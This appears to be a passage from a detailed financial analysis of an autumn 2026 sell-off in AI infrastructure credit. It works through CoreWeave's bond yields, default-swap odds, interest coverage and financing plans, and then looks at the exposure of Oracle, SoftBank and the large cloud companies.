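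Broadcom chief Hock Tan's remark on Monday that capital had become AI's main constraint supports the same explanation. He was in a good position to know, since Broadcom sells chips to the companies doing the building. Barclays' downgrade of Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise on Wednesday helps explain why those two shares did so badly, but it can't explain the fall in bonds, which came a day earlier.

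Also on Wednesday, the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if the current pace continued. A company records an impairment when an asset is worth less than the value in its accounts. Gartner also expected more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). This warning, too, came after the selling had begun.

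### The Goldman Sachs warning

At the end of the week the bank Goldman Sachs circulated a gloomy note by its strategist Louis Miller, which Wallstreetcn describes in detail. The note includes the week's losses and Friday's options trading, so it is an interpretation of the sell-off that came too late to have caused it.

Miller's main evidence was a comparison of hyperscalers' bonds with their shares. Credit spreads on the bonds were at their widest of the year, although spreads for well-rated companies in general were still narrow. When hyperscalers' spreads were last about this wide, in July, their share prices were roughly 15% lower. Miller concluded that either bond investors were too pessimistic or the shares had about 15% left to fall. One earlier episode is weak evidence for such a precise estimate, but the wider spreads do show that lenders had become warier of even the strongest AI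 borrowers.

He thought investors had shifted from arguing about the next quarter's profits to arguing about whether the build-out could be financed and what it would earn. He also thought AI capital spending had probably peaked, at least in its growth rate. Goldman put growth in hyperscalers' capital spending at 116% in the third quarter, compared with the 84% that Fitzgerald calculated for the four largest spenders. Forecasters expected growth to slow to about 20% by the end of 2027.

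Such a slowdown would affect profits well beyond the hyperscalers because of how companies account for equipment. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia books the sale at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. A spending boom therefore raises total corporate profits first and lowers them later. Goldman estimated that hyperscalers' capital spending, after depreciation, would add about 11 percentage points to S&P 500 earnings-per-share growth in 2026 and 7 points in 2027, then subtract 1 point in 2028.

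### Rates or returns?

One explanation is that interest rates rose until the weakest borrowers could no longer cope, and CoreWeave happened to be one of them. Rates had been climbing for some time, and the most indebted companies normally get into trouble first. Shares of small companies, which also tend to depend on borrowing, had been falling for six weeks. Goldman's basket of debt-sensitive shares was also lagging the market, and Miller wrote that financial conditions had turned from a help into a drag.

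The other explanation is that investors had lost faith in what AI would earn, and higher rates only exposed the problem. This fits the pattern of losses better. Utilities and real estate companies carry a lot of debt, and their stocks usually fall when rates rise, yet both groups gained between 1% and 2% that week. On Friday morning, when CoreWeave was the biggest loser on 24/7 Wall St.'s list, one of the biggest gainers was Affirm, which borrows money to lend to shoppers.

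Shares of companies that sold to data centers also fell heavily, even when those companies had little need to borrow. Goldman's group of neoclouds lost 24.8% in five days, while makers of optical networking gear lost 21.4% and makers of memory chips lost 16.6%. The St. Louis Fed's economists had found that chip makers were funding their growth with their own money, so refinancing costs can't explain much of the drop in chip stocks. Shareholders in those companies had more reason to worry about customers' future orders.

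Miller's figures give another reason to doubt the rate explanation. Goldman tracks a group of companies whose business AI threatens, and their shares rose 3.5% in the same week. Doubts about AI give investors a reason to prefer those companies, but a general rise in interest rates does not. Since October 6, the S&P 500 without its AI companies had also beaten the full index by 5.86 percentage points, gaining nearly 4% while the full index lost about 2%.

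The two readings overlap because whether a data center is worth building depends on the interest rate. A data center that earns 12% a year makes a profit on money borrowed at 9% and a loss on money borrowed at 15%. Investors could therefore lose confidence in a project without lowering their forecast of AI revenue. Lenders' doubts can also be self-fulfilling, because a company is more likely to default if it has to pay 15% than if it pays 9%.

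Most likely, investors began to doubt that the riskier AI companies could keep raising money, and months of rising rates made that doubt more serious. The inflation report then made Wednesday's selling worse. If rates had been lower, CoreWeave might have refinanced easily, and the doubts might have surfaced a year later or never. But rates were probably not the only cause, because a rate shock alone would have hurt utilities more and memory chips less.

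The way investors had placed their money also contributed to the size of the fall. Most of the S&P 500's 12% gain for the year had come from AI-related technology shares, and its median company was up only about 6%. Hedge funds had borrowed relatively little compared with the past five years, but according to Goldman they held an unusually large part of their money in stocks that swing more than the market. With so many investors in the same shares, a little news may have been enough to start a rush to sell.

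## Why did lenders lose confidence in CoreWeave?

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers that it mostly rents from other companies, and sells the computing power to businesses that train and run AI models. It was founded in 2017 and went public on Nasdaq in March 2025. CoreWeave (2026) reported that its sites had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, and that it had contracts for 3.7 gigawatts. Second-quarter revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $2.58 billion, but the company lost $626 million.

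A few customers account for much of CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue customers have contracted to pay. In late 2025, Fortune (2025) named Meta, OpenAI and Poolside, a startup that makes AI for programmers, among those customers. Meta committed another $21 billion in March 2026, according to Converge Digest. That equaled about a fifth of the backlog, which stood at $99.4 billion at the end of that month. Lenders have little reason to doubt that Meta can pay, but they have more reason to worry about AI labs and startups, which depend on investors for much of their money.

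### Who gets paid first

CoreWeave borrows both through its parent company and through subsidiaries. For a large contract, it usually sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and borrows against them and the customer's promised payments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed seven of these loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*. The cash from each deal goes into a separate account and pays that deal's loan first, and the parent gets what remains. Under one of the agreements, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer contract weakens, so the parent would receive less.

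The parent company has debts of its own. It has sold ordinary bonds and convertible notes without collateral, and it owes money to suppliers that let it pay for equipment later. It must also fund any part of a project that the deal loan doesn't cover. CoreWeave says these loans can finance 70% to 100% of the cost, so the parent might have to supply up to $1.5 billion of a $5 billion project.

The chips and contracts belong to subsidiaries, and the parent can use their cash only after the subsidiaries have paid their own lenders. The parent's bondholders therefore rank behind those lenders, even if no clause in the bonds requires it. Bankers call this structural subordination.

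Suppose a company owes $30 billion on deal loans and $15 billion on unsecured bonds, and its chips and contracts sell for $33 billion in a bankruptcy. The deal lenders get all their money back. The bondholders share the remaining $3 billion and recover 20 cents on the dollar. If the sale raises only $27 billion, the bondholders get nothing from it.

CoreWeave's bondholders may also have to share the parent company's other assets with the lenders that financed its chips. Of CoreWeave's $35.1 billion of debt at the end of June, $31.4 billion, including the parent's own bonds, was recourse debt, which gives the lender a claim on CoreWeave itself. If a chip lender with recourse sells the chips for less than it is owed, it can claim the shortfall from the parent, in competition with the bondholders.

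### How far the bonds fell

CoreWeave's shares lost about 15.5% on October 14, their worst day since February, and about 25% over the week. Its bonds fell nearly as much, which is unusual because bondholders get paid before shareholders.

Reports that week gave different yields partly because they covered different bonds. The yield that passed 16% was on a bond that CoreWeave issued in April. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) identifies it as a dollar bond due in October 2031. Phillips and Peck charted the yield on a bond due in July 2032, which rose above 15%. That bond is probably the one CoreWeave sold in June at a yield of 9.675%, covered in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

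A bond's price can be calculated from its coupon (the yearly interest on its face value), its maturity and its yield. Companies usually set the coupon so that a new bond sells for about $100 per $100 of face value. The table therefore uses assumed coupons of 9.675% for the June bond and 9.75% for the April bond, paid twice a year.

| Bond | Assumed coupon | Yield in mid-October | Price per $100 |
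|---|---|---|---|
| Due October 2031, issued in April | 9.75% | 16% | $79 |
| Due July 2032, issued in June | 9.675% | 15% | $80 |

The 2031 bond had five years left, with ten half-yearly payments of $4.875 and a final repayment of $100. At a yield of 16% a year, or 8% per half-year, the ten payments have a present value of $32.70 and the final repayment $46.30, for a price of $79. If the coupon were actually 9%, the price would be about $76.50. *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026) reports that bonds due in 2031 and 2032 traded as low as the mid-70s on October 15, which fits a peak yield of around 17%.

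Investors who bought the June bond at issue had lost about a fifth of their money in four months, excluding interest. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% on October 14, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was the highest average in 18 months, but little more than half the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. Traders usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least 10 percentage points more than a Treasury of similar maturity, and CoreWeave's bonds had reached that level.

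A buyer could pay $79 without expecting to lose money. Four years of interest at $9.75 a year would total $39. If CoreWeave then defaulted and bondholders recovered $40, the buyer would have the $79 back, but no return for four years of risk. The buyer would lose money if CoreWeave defaulted earlier or if bondholders recovered only $20.

### What did a 63% chance of default mean?

The price of a credit default swap on CoreWeave's debt, which insures a lender against default, reached about 1,000 basis points in the same week. According to Reuters, that price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

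The conversion assumes that the fee just covers the seller's expected losses. If s is the yearly fee, T the number of years and R the share of their money that lenders recover, the chance of default is:

P = 1 − exp(−s × T ÷ (1 − R))

The Reuters figure fits a recovery of about 50%. The convention for unsecured bonds is 40%, which gives 57%.

The second column of results uses a later price. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's CDS reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25.

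| Share that lenders recover | Default within five years at 1,000 basis points | At 1,314 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 56% |
| 40% | 57% | 67% |
| 50% | 63% | 73% |

Prior's figure of 68% fits an assumed recovery of about 42%. With the same recovery assumption for both figures, the risk rose by about 10 percentage points from October, rather than the 5 points between the published 63% and 68%.

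The table also shows that a given CDS price implies a lower chance of default when lenders expect to recover less, because each default costs the seller more. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders are repaid after many other lenders, so a 40% recovery may be too optimistic for them. If they expected to recover 20%, a price of 1,000 basis points implied a slightly less than even chance of default, with heavier losses if CoreWeave did default.

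Even that probably overstates the chance of default that sellers expected, because they also charge extra for a risk that is most likely to hit when their other AI investments are doing badly. If 3 of the 10 percentage points were this extra charge, the remaining 7 would imply a 44% chance of default at the usual 40% recovery. Demand for the insurance can also push up its price. A bank that has already lent to CoreWeave may buy the insurance because it has reached its limit for a single borrower, even if its opinion of the company hasn't changed.

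Past default rates are another reason for some caution about these figures. Roughly one in six companies with a single-B rating, a middling junk grade, has defaulted within five years, as have a little under half of those rated CCC or worse. A 57% or 63% chance of default would make CoreWeave a worse risk than the typical company in the weakest group. That is possible for a company that has to raise so much money every year, but it would be odd for one whose revenue had nearly tripled.

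### Can CoreWeave pay its interest?

CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on November 10. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives these figures.

| July–September 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66bn |
| Operating income | $207m |
| Interest | $846m |
| Net loss | $709m |
| Debt at the end of September | about $46.9bn |
| Backlog at the end of September | $132.5bn |

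CoreWeave's operating income, which is what it earned after running costs and wear on its equipment but before interest and tax, covered about a quarter of its interest. The third-quarter net loss brought the total for nine months to $2.08 billion. In October, analysts had expected a loss of $2.13 billion for the whole year.

CoreWeave's revenue had grown 168% since the third quarter of 2025, but its interest had grown 173%, so interest still equaled 23% of revenue. This was somewhat better than the second quarter, when interest equaled 25% of revenue and CoreWeave made a small operating loss.

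CoreWeave's forecast suggests that its operating income will continue to fall short of its interest costs for the rest of 2026. It expects adjusted operating income of $1.275–1.375 billion for the year on revenue of $13–13.3 billion. Subtracting the first-half results leaves a margin of about 14% for the second half, but CoreWeave would need around 23% to cover interest. The adjusted figure also leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares.

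People who lend against equipment often prefer a different measure, EBITDA, which is income before interest, tax and depreciation. CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA in the second quarter was $1.51 billion, more than twice its $640 million of interest. The two measures differ mostly because EBITDA leaves out $1.39 billion of depreciation, which takes no cash when a company records it. CoreWeave was therefore in no danger of missing an interest payment that quarter.

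But CoreWeave borrowed to buy the chips and has to repay the loans while the chips still earn money. Depreciation is a rough stand-in for those repayments. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's operations brought in $3.7 billion of cash, and it repaid $5.2 billion of debt. Some of those repayments were probably voluntary early refinancings. It also spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment, and covered the shortfall by raising $16.7 billion of new debt and $3 billion from new shares.

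#### The same debt at 7% and at 16%

Interest on $46.9 billion of debt would cost CoreWeave $3.3 billion a year at 7% and $7.5 billion at 16%. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $14.6 billion a year, so interest would take 22% of revenue at the lower rate and 51% at the higher one. At its current size, CoreWeave could not plausibly raise its margins enough to cover interest at 16%.

CoreWeave's actual interest rate is much closer to the first number. Its third-quarter interest comes to $3.4 billion a year, or 7.2% of its debt at the end of September. That understates the rate, because CoreWeave borrowed much of the money partway through the quarter. Measured against the average of its June and September debt, the rate is about 8.3%. At that rate, CoreWeave's interest bill will rise to around $970 million a quarter even if it borrows nothing more.

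The 16% rate matters only for new unsecured borrowing. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of debt to repay within 12 months. If it replaced all of that at 16% instead of 9%, it would pay an extra $525 million a year, which is more than half of one quarter's interest. That would be a significant expense, but far less than the extra $4.2 billion it would pay if the higher rate applied to all its debt. The greater danger was that CoreWeave would be unable to raise the money for data centers it had already promised to customers.

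#### Why some reports put the debt at $50 billion

In mid-October, Reuters put CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion, while the company's latest balance sheet, from the end of June, showed $35.1 billion.

The balance sheet also included $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities, mostly what CoreWeave owed on rented data centers. Debt and leases together came to $51.4 billion, which may be the source of Reuters' $50 billion figure. Reuters may instead have estimated how much CoreWeave had borrowed since June. Debt grew by almost $12 billion in the third quarter, to $46.9 billion, and at that pace it would have been close to $49 billion by mid-October. Either way, $50 billion described CoreWeave's obligations better than the June debt figure did.

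### The case against CoreWeave and Michael Intrator's reply

Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson has been among CoreWeave's best-known critics since 2025. He mainly argues that CoreWeave earns less on what it builds than it pays to borrow, so growth makes the problem larger. Another analyst, whom Dina quotes, called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" after the November results.

The accounts mostly support Luria so far. Third-quarter operating income was about $830 million at an annual rate, less than 2% of the $46.7 billion of property and equipment that CoreWeave owned in June. The comparison is harsh because some of that equipment was still waiting for a finished building and earned nothing. A fair test would count only data centers that have run at full capacity for a year or more, but CoreWeave's overall accounts mix those with unfinished ones.

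Other critics worry more about the chips. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg describes the fear that the chips will lose value as Nvidia releases better ones, forcing CoreWeave to spend heavily again to keep its customers. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If the servers were profitable for only four years, yearly depreciation would be about 50% higher, and the third quarter's small operating profit would become a large loss. Lenders would also recover less from any chips they seized.

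Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's co-founder and chief executive, disputes this with evidence from his own order book. In August he told analysts that rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). If that lasts, six years may even be too short. This evidence is relevant because obsolete chips don't get more expensive to rent. However, it came from a time of shortage, which may end before the multi-year loans are repaid.

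He also cited CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue. In October management said that the backlog, then $104 billion, could cover the company's debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) noted that part of this revenue depended on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service. By the end of September the backlog was $132.5 billion, nearly three times the debt.

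Only part of CoreWeave's revenue is available to lenders, though. In the second quarter, 59% was left after running costs other than depreciation. At that margin, the whole backlog would yield about $78 billion. Repaying the existing debt would take $46.9 billion, leaving $31 billion for interest and for all the chips CoreWeave still has to buy to serve those customers. It will need many more chips, because delivering the backlog at the third quarter's pace would take nine years. It plans capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026 alone.

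This estimate leaves out what the chips might earn after the first contracts end, which could be a lot if Intrator is right about old chips. Still, it suggests the backlog is too small to protect the lenders without further borrowing or later customers. Intrator was unmoved by the October selling, and wrote in a memo to staff on October 14 that there would be times "when the market misunderstands and acts irrationally".

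The market's reaction probably overstated the risk that CoreWeave would default soon, since the company had customers, growing revenue and $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of June. But lenders had good reason to ask for more than the 9.675% they had accepted that month, because CoreWeave's earnings covered a quarter of its interest and other lenders had first claim on most of its cash.

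### Borrowing without the bond market

On the November 10 earnings call, Intrator said CoreWeave would not use the unsecured debt market at current yields, and added, "Nor do we need to." Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said the company did not intend to sell more unsecured parent-level debt through 2027 at those yields. He projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period. CoreWeave could sell unsecured bonds again without contradicting these statements if yields fell far enough.

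CoreWeave plans to get the money mainly from customer prepayments, supplier credit, its own cash flow and loans backed by customer contracts. It was preparing a new loan of this last kind and expected it to be rated investment grade. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds. The rates differ because the lenders have different claims. A lender with first call on payments from Meta depends mostly on Meta to be repaid, while an unsecured bondholder depends on whatever cash reaches the parent company.

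CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. It said customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, sometimes for the full value of the contract. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) points out that this money doesn't show up as debt. It carries no stated interest. Customers wouldn't pay years ahead for computing power they could easily get elsewhere.

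But prepayments create an obligation. If a customer pays $500 million at the start of a five-year contract, CoreWeave can immediately spend the money on chips. It then records $100 million of revenue each year but receives no more cash. It still has to pay for power, staff and rent each year, and it can't use that contract's revenue to pay bondholders. The more of its backlog customers have prepaid, the less of it can service debt.

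CoreWeave was already relying on customer advances. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, calculates that customers advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter. That was more than the total cash from CoreWeave's operations, so they would have used up cash without the advances. Even with the advances, CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more than it brought in.

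Another weakness, according to Cape Fear Advisors, is that between 43% and 62% of the principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 is outside the deal loans, if the third quarter's pace continues. The parent company will have to find that money. Until now it has been able to sell bonds and convertible notes, and it raised about $4.2 billion from convertible notes in the third quarter alone. It could also sell up to 35 million shares under a new program. At CoreWeave's November 10 market value of $22.4 billion, or about $40 a share, the whole program would raise around $1.4 billion.

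CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% in late trading on the evening of the results, after falling more than 40% in the previous month (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Scott (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%*, reports an 18% gain after the results but says the bond market gave the opposite signal. The bonds still yielded around 15% the day after the results, and CDS prices climbed to their record on November 25.

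Shareholders and bondholders can reasonably disagree about such a plan. Shareholders gain if cheap contract-backed loans let CoreWeave keep growing. Bondholders get the same coupon however large the company becomes, and each new deal loan puts another lender ahead of them for repayment. The promise not to issue more unsecured bonds helps them, but apparently it wasn't enough to reassure them. Banks preparing to lend to CoreWeave may also have bought CDS to limit their risk, which would have raised the price of CDS for reasons unrelated to the company's results.

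### Other neoclouds and CoreWeave's landlords

Investors also sold other neoclouds. These companies had different customers and debts, so the case against CoreWeave applies to some more than others.

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, signed a contract with Microsoft in September 2025 worth $17.4–19.4 billion through 2031. IREN, an Australian company that began as a bitcoin miner, signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025, 20% of it prepaid. Microsoft has one of the best credit ratings of any company, so the main risk in both contracts is that Nebius or IREN delivers late or spends too much. Both have also raised a lot of money from convertible notes, which they would have to repay in cash if their shares stayed low.

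In November 2025, a subsidiary of Applied Digital sold $2.35 billion of secured junk bonds to build data centers in North Dakota. The bonds have a 9.25% coupon and are due in 2030. CoreWeave is the data centers' tenant, so investors in the bonds are exposed to its credit even though it doesn't count them in its debt.

CoreWeave's obligations to its landlords have grown quickly. The operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet doubled from $8.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $16.3 billion six months later. Many of these landlords have lenders of their own.

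If CoreWeave went bankrupt, US law would let it choose which leases to keep. It would have to pay any missed rent on the leases it kept and continue paying them in full. It would have a strong reason to keep any site where a paying customer's chips were running, because it would lose the customer without the building. Investors in a good single-tenant site might then be repaid in full while CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders took heavy losses.

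But if CoreWeave gave up a site, the law would limit the landlord's claim for lost rent to one year's worth or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. For example, a landlord might owe $800 million on its bonds and have a lease that brings in $120 million a year and has 14 years to run. It could claim 2.1 years of rent, or $252 million, as an unsecured creditor. If unsecured creditors recovered 20%, it would receive about $50 million.

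The bondholders would then depend on a new tenant. As long as power and finished buildings are scarce, the bondholders might find one within months, perhaps at a higher rent. But CoreWeave would be most likely to give up sites when demand for AI computing was weak, and other neoclouds would probably be giving up buildings then too.

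## Did the doubts reach Oracle, SoftBank and the largest cloud companies?

The selling spread from CoreWeave to much larger borrowers within a day or two. Oracle's shares fell 8.83% on October 14 (Lee, 2026, *Black Thursday*). KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports that the price of insuring Oracle's debt through five-year credit default swaps (CDS) rose 26 basis points the same night, to a record 288. For SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the price rose 24 points to 424. CDS on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia also hit records, though at much lower prices.

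Under the usual assumption that creditors recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, those prices imply a 21% chance that Oracle defaults within five years and a 30% chance that SoftBank does, compared with 57% for CoreWeave.

### Oracle's debt and leases

Oracle owed $125.3 billion at the end of August, more than two and a half times what CoreWeave owed a month later, but it can afford the interest far more easily. According to Oracle (2026), its operating income in the three months to August was $6.7 billion, almost five times its interest of $1.4 billion. CoreWeave's operating income covered about a quarter of its interest.

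Oracle also has longer to repay. Using the company's annual report, Cape Fear Advisors finds in *Oracle, Adding It Up* that $90.3 billion of the $130.1 billion Oracle owed in May falls due after May 2031, some of it as late as 2066. Only $7.6 billion was due within a year of the August accounts. Refinancing that amount at an interest rate 3 percentage points higher would add about $230 million a year, or 4%, to Oracle's interest bill.

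Oracle still needs outside money because its capital spending exceeds the cash its operations bring in. In the quarter, it spent $28.5 billion and its operations brought in $23.1 billion, so free cash flow was −$5.4 billion. The $23.1 billion included $11.4 billion that customers had paid long before Oracle would deliver the service. Accountants treat such early payments partly as borrowing, and Oracle records interest on them. Without these payments, free cash flow would have been −$16.8 billion.

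New debt had become more expensive well before October. Oracle sold 30-year bonds at 5.95% in September 2025 and at 6.70% in February 2026, though part of the increase may have come from higher Treasury yields.

Oracle's leases are a larger commitment than its bonds. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) puts the total for leases that had not yet started at the end of August at $288 billion. The total had been $248 billion nine months earlier and about $100 billion in August 2025. According to an Oracle filing quoted by TechRadar, leases of this kind, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, generally run for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over such terms, $288 billion comes to $15–19 billion a year. At a discount rate of 6.5%, payments of that size over 17 years are worth about $170 billion today, more than all of Oracle's borrowings.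 The true present value is somewhat lower because many of the leases start later.

Rating agencies disagreed about how serious this was. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*, written when the lease total was $248 billion, reports that Fitch rated Oracle BBB, two steps above junk, with a stable outlook. Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks, meaning a downgrade was more likely than an upgrade. Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, describes Oracle as the largest non-financial borrower in the main index of investment-grade US corporate bonds. If Oracle fell to junk, funds that follow the index would have to sell its bonds, and the junk market would need to absorb an unusually large amount of debt. Bondholders could therefore lose money even if Oracle were nowhere near default.

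Oracle had arranged its funding so that it would not need to sell bonds in the autumn. In June, it said it expected to raise about $40 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027 and planned to issue no more debt in calendar 2026. By the end of August, it had sold $20 billion of new shares, which probably counts toward the $40 billion, and held $36.4 billion in cash. The same shares would have brought in less after October 14. Because Oracle planned no new debt that year, the October price of its CDS had little immediate effect on its borrowing costs.

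### How much of Oracle's business depends on OpenAI?

Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue was $664 billion at the end of August, more than seven times the $90 billion of revenue it expects this fiscal year. News reports commonly attribute about $300 billion of it to OpenAI, which would be about 45% of the backlog.

That number is an estimate. Cape Fear Advisors looked for it in Oracle's filings and both companies' statements but didn't find it. Accounting rules don't require a company to name the customers who have promised it future revenue, only to disclose those that provide 10% or more of past revenue, and Oracle had none in the year to May. The estimate is still plausible because the two companies have announced data centers together, and in June 2025 Oracle disclosed a contract with an unnamed customer worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028.

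OpenAI already uses a good deal of this capacity. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts in September that six of the eight buildings at the company's site in Abilene, Texas, were finished and that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to Wallstreetcn. The risk is therefore mostly that OpenAI won't be able to keep paying as the bills grow.

Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI left. In its annual report, Oracle warns that data-center leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". If a customer signs for five years and Oracle has leased the building for 15, Oracle must find other customers for the remaining ten years, when the chips will be old.

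Oracle's older businesses could cover part of those costs. Customers pay nearly $20 billion a year for support of software they already use, and this income has barely changed in three years. Cloud applications, such as accounting programs, bring in almost $17 billion more. Interest and the new rents together would take $21–25 billion of that $37 billion before Oracle paid any staff. Oracle could easily pay its interest without OpenAI, but it probably couldn't also afford years of rent on empty data centers without deep cuts elsewhere.

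Oracle has answered these worries several times. In February it said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments, but Fortune reported that Oracle's shares fell anyway. In September, management said Oracle would not need to raise extra capital for more than $30 billion of newly signed AI contracts, because customers would pay in advance or bring their own hardware. It also said delays at sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin would not affect revenue or profit forecasts for the fiscal year.

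Magouyrk's most useful evidence was that every AI chip whose contract ended in the June–August quarter was rented out again at a price 20% above the previous contract, and most of those chips were at least four years old. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time. This supports the claim by CoreWeave's chief executive that older chips were holding their value. But relatively few chips are four years old, because most of the build-out came later. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 chips to customers in that quarter alone. If OpenAI gave up a large share of its capacity, Oracle would have to rent out far more chips at once, quite possibly when other AI companies were also cutting back.

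### SoftBank's bet on OpenAI

SoftBank invests in other companies and gets most of its money from selling assets and borrowing. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, has made AI the center of its strategy. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by early October, including a new payment of $10 billion, for a stake of about 13%.

SoftBank pays for such stakes mainly by selling bonds, selling assets and borrowing against shares it owns, notably in the chip designer Arm. In September it raised $11.1 billion in what Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) calls the largest corporate junk bond sale on record. The highest coupon on the new bonds was 9.75%. In 2025 it sold its whole stake in Nvidia. If the shares securing a loan fall below an agreed value, the lender can demand cash or more shares, and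 can sell the collateral if SoftBank doesn't provide either.

SoftBank limits its borrowing using its loan-to-value ratio, which compares its net debt with the value of its investments. The ratio was 13% at the end of June, and the company aims to keep it below 25%. A fall in technology shares raises the ratio even if SoftBank borrows nothing more.

Suppose SoftBank's investments are worth $100 billion and its net debt is $13 billion, a ratio of 13%. If the investments lose 30% of their value, the ratio rises to 18.6%. If they lose 48%, it reaches the 25% limit. Now suppose SoftBank first borrows another $10 billion and invests it, which raises the ratio to 20.9%. A fall of only 16% would then take it to the limit. SoftBank's real investments are worth more than $100 billion, so its September bond sale raised the ratio by less, but each new purchase with borrowed money raises it further.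 At the limit, SoftBank would have to stop buying or sell investments, probably at low prices.

When technology shares slumped in 2022, SoftBank's Vision Funds, which invest in startups, lost about $24 billion in six months. SoftBank cut new investment sharply and sold a large part of its holding in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. It could raise cash quickly because Alibaba's shares were publicly traded. SoftBank would find it much harder to sell its 13% stake in OpenAI, which is a private company.

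The 13% ratio is the best evidence that SoftBank was in no immediate trouble, but it dates from June, when SoftBank's shares reached their record. It also depends on what OpenAI is worth, and private companies usually get a new valuation only when they raise money. In October OpenAI was trying to raise funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $1.4 trillion because some investors had hesitated. At the lower valuation, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $163 billion, more than the $157 billion at which the stock market valued all of SoftBank on October 22. Investors often value holding companies at less than their assets minus their debts, but a gap this large suggests that many also doubted the OpenAI valuation.

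Lenders became nervous about SoftBank before its shareholders did. The price of insuring its debt with credit-default swaps (CDS) was already at a three-year high on October 2, after a 24% rise in its shares, according to *소프트뱅크 CDS 3년래 최고치에도 주가 24% 급등* (황, 2026). CoreWeave therefore can't have started the worry about SoftBank's debt, though it made the worry worse. By October 20 the CDS price had reached 432 basis points, the highest since November 2022 and more than 130 points above Nissan's, the next highest among large Japanese companies. SoftBank's shares fell 6.9% on October 22, leaving them down more than 30% in the month and by half since June 2.

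David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to bet on many numbers and now bets only on red or black. James Athey, a bond manager at Marlborough, called SoftBank's strategy too aggressive and too concentrated. Kazuyuki Muramatsu of Nagomi Capital said the damage could compound, because losses on AI investments could lead lenders to charge SoftBank more for its next loan.

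SoftBank was still considering a further investment in OpenAI and was in talks to acquire Allied Universal, an American security company worth tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg expected SoftBank's cash outflows to exceed its inflows by at least $6 billion in the fiscal year to March 2027. That shortfall is manageable for a company that can raise $11.1 billion in one bond sale, but it would become a problem if investors refused to buy its next bonds.

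### Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

A BNN Bloomberg report on October 15 cited Alphabet as an example of a giant with strained cash flow. The late-October results supported that, since of the four companies only Microsoft had positive free cash flow for the quarter.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did not lower their spending forecasts when they reported results two weeks after the sell-off. Microsoft made a small cut, which it blamed on late deliveries, not on a shortage of money.

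These companies can reverse a negative free cash flow more easily than a neocloud can. Amazon could have closed its $35 billion gap for the quarter by spending 45% less on property and equipment, and it would still have spent more than $42 billion. A sudden cut would waste some half-finished projects and might leave Amazon short of capacity. But its retail and cloud businesses would continue to earn money, whereas CoreWeave has to finish its data centers to collect most of its contracted revenue.

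Higher spreads do little harm to a borrower like Amazon. If it sold $100 billion of bonds and lenders asked for half a percentage point more than before, the extra interest would be $500 million a year, or about 1% of the cash its operations produced in one quarter. This helps explain how Amazon could become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer.

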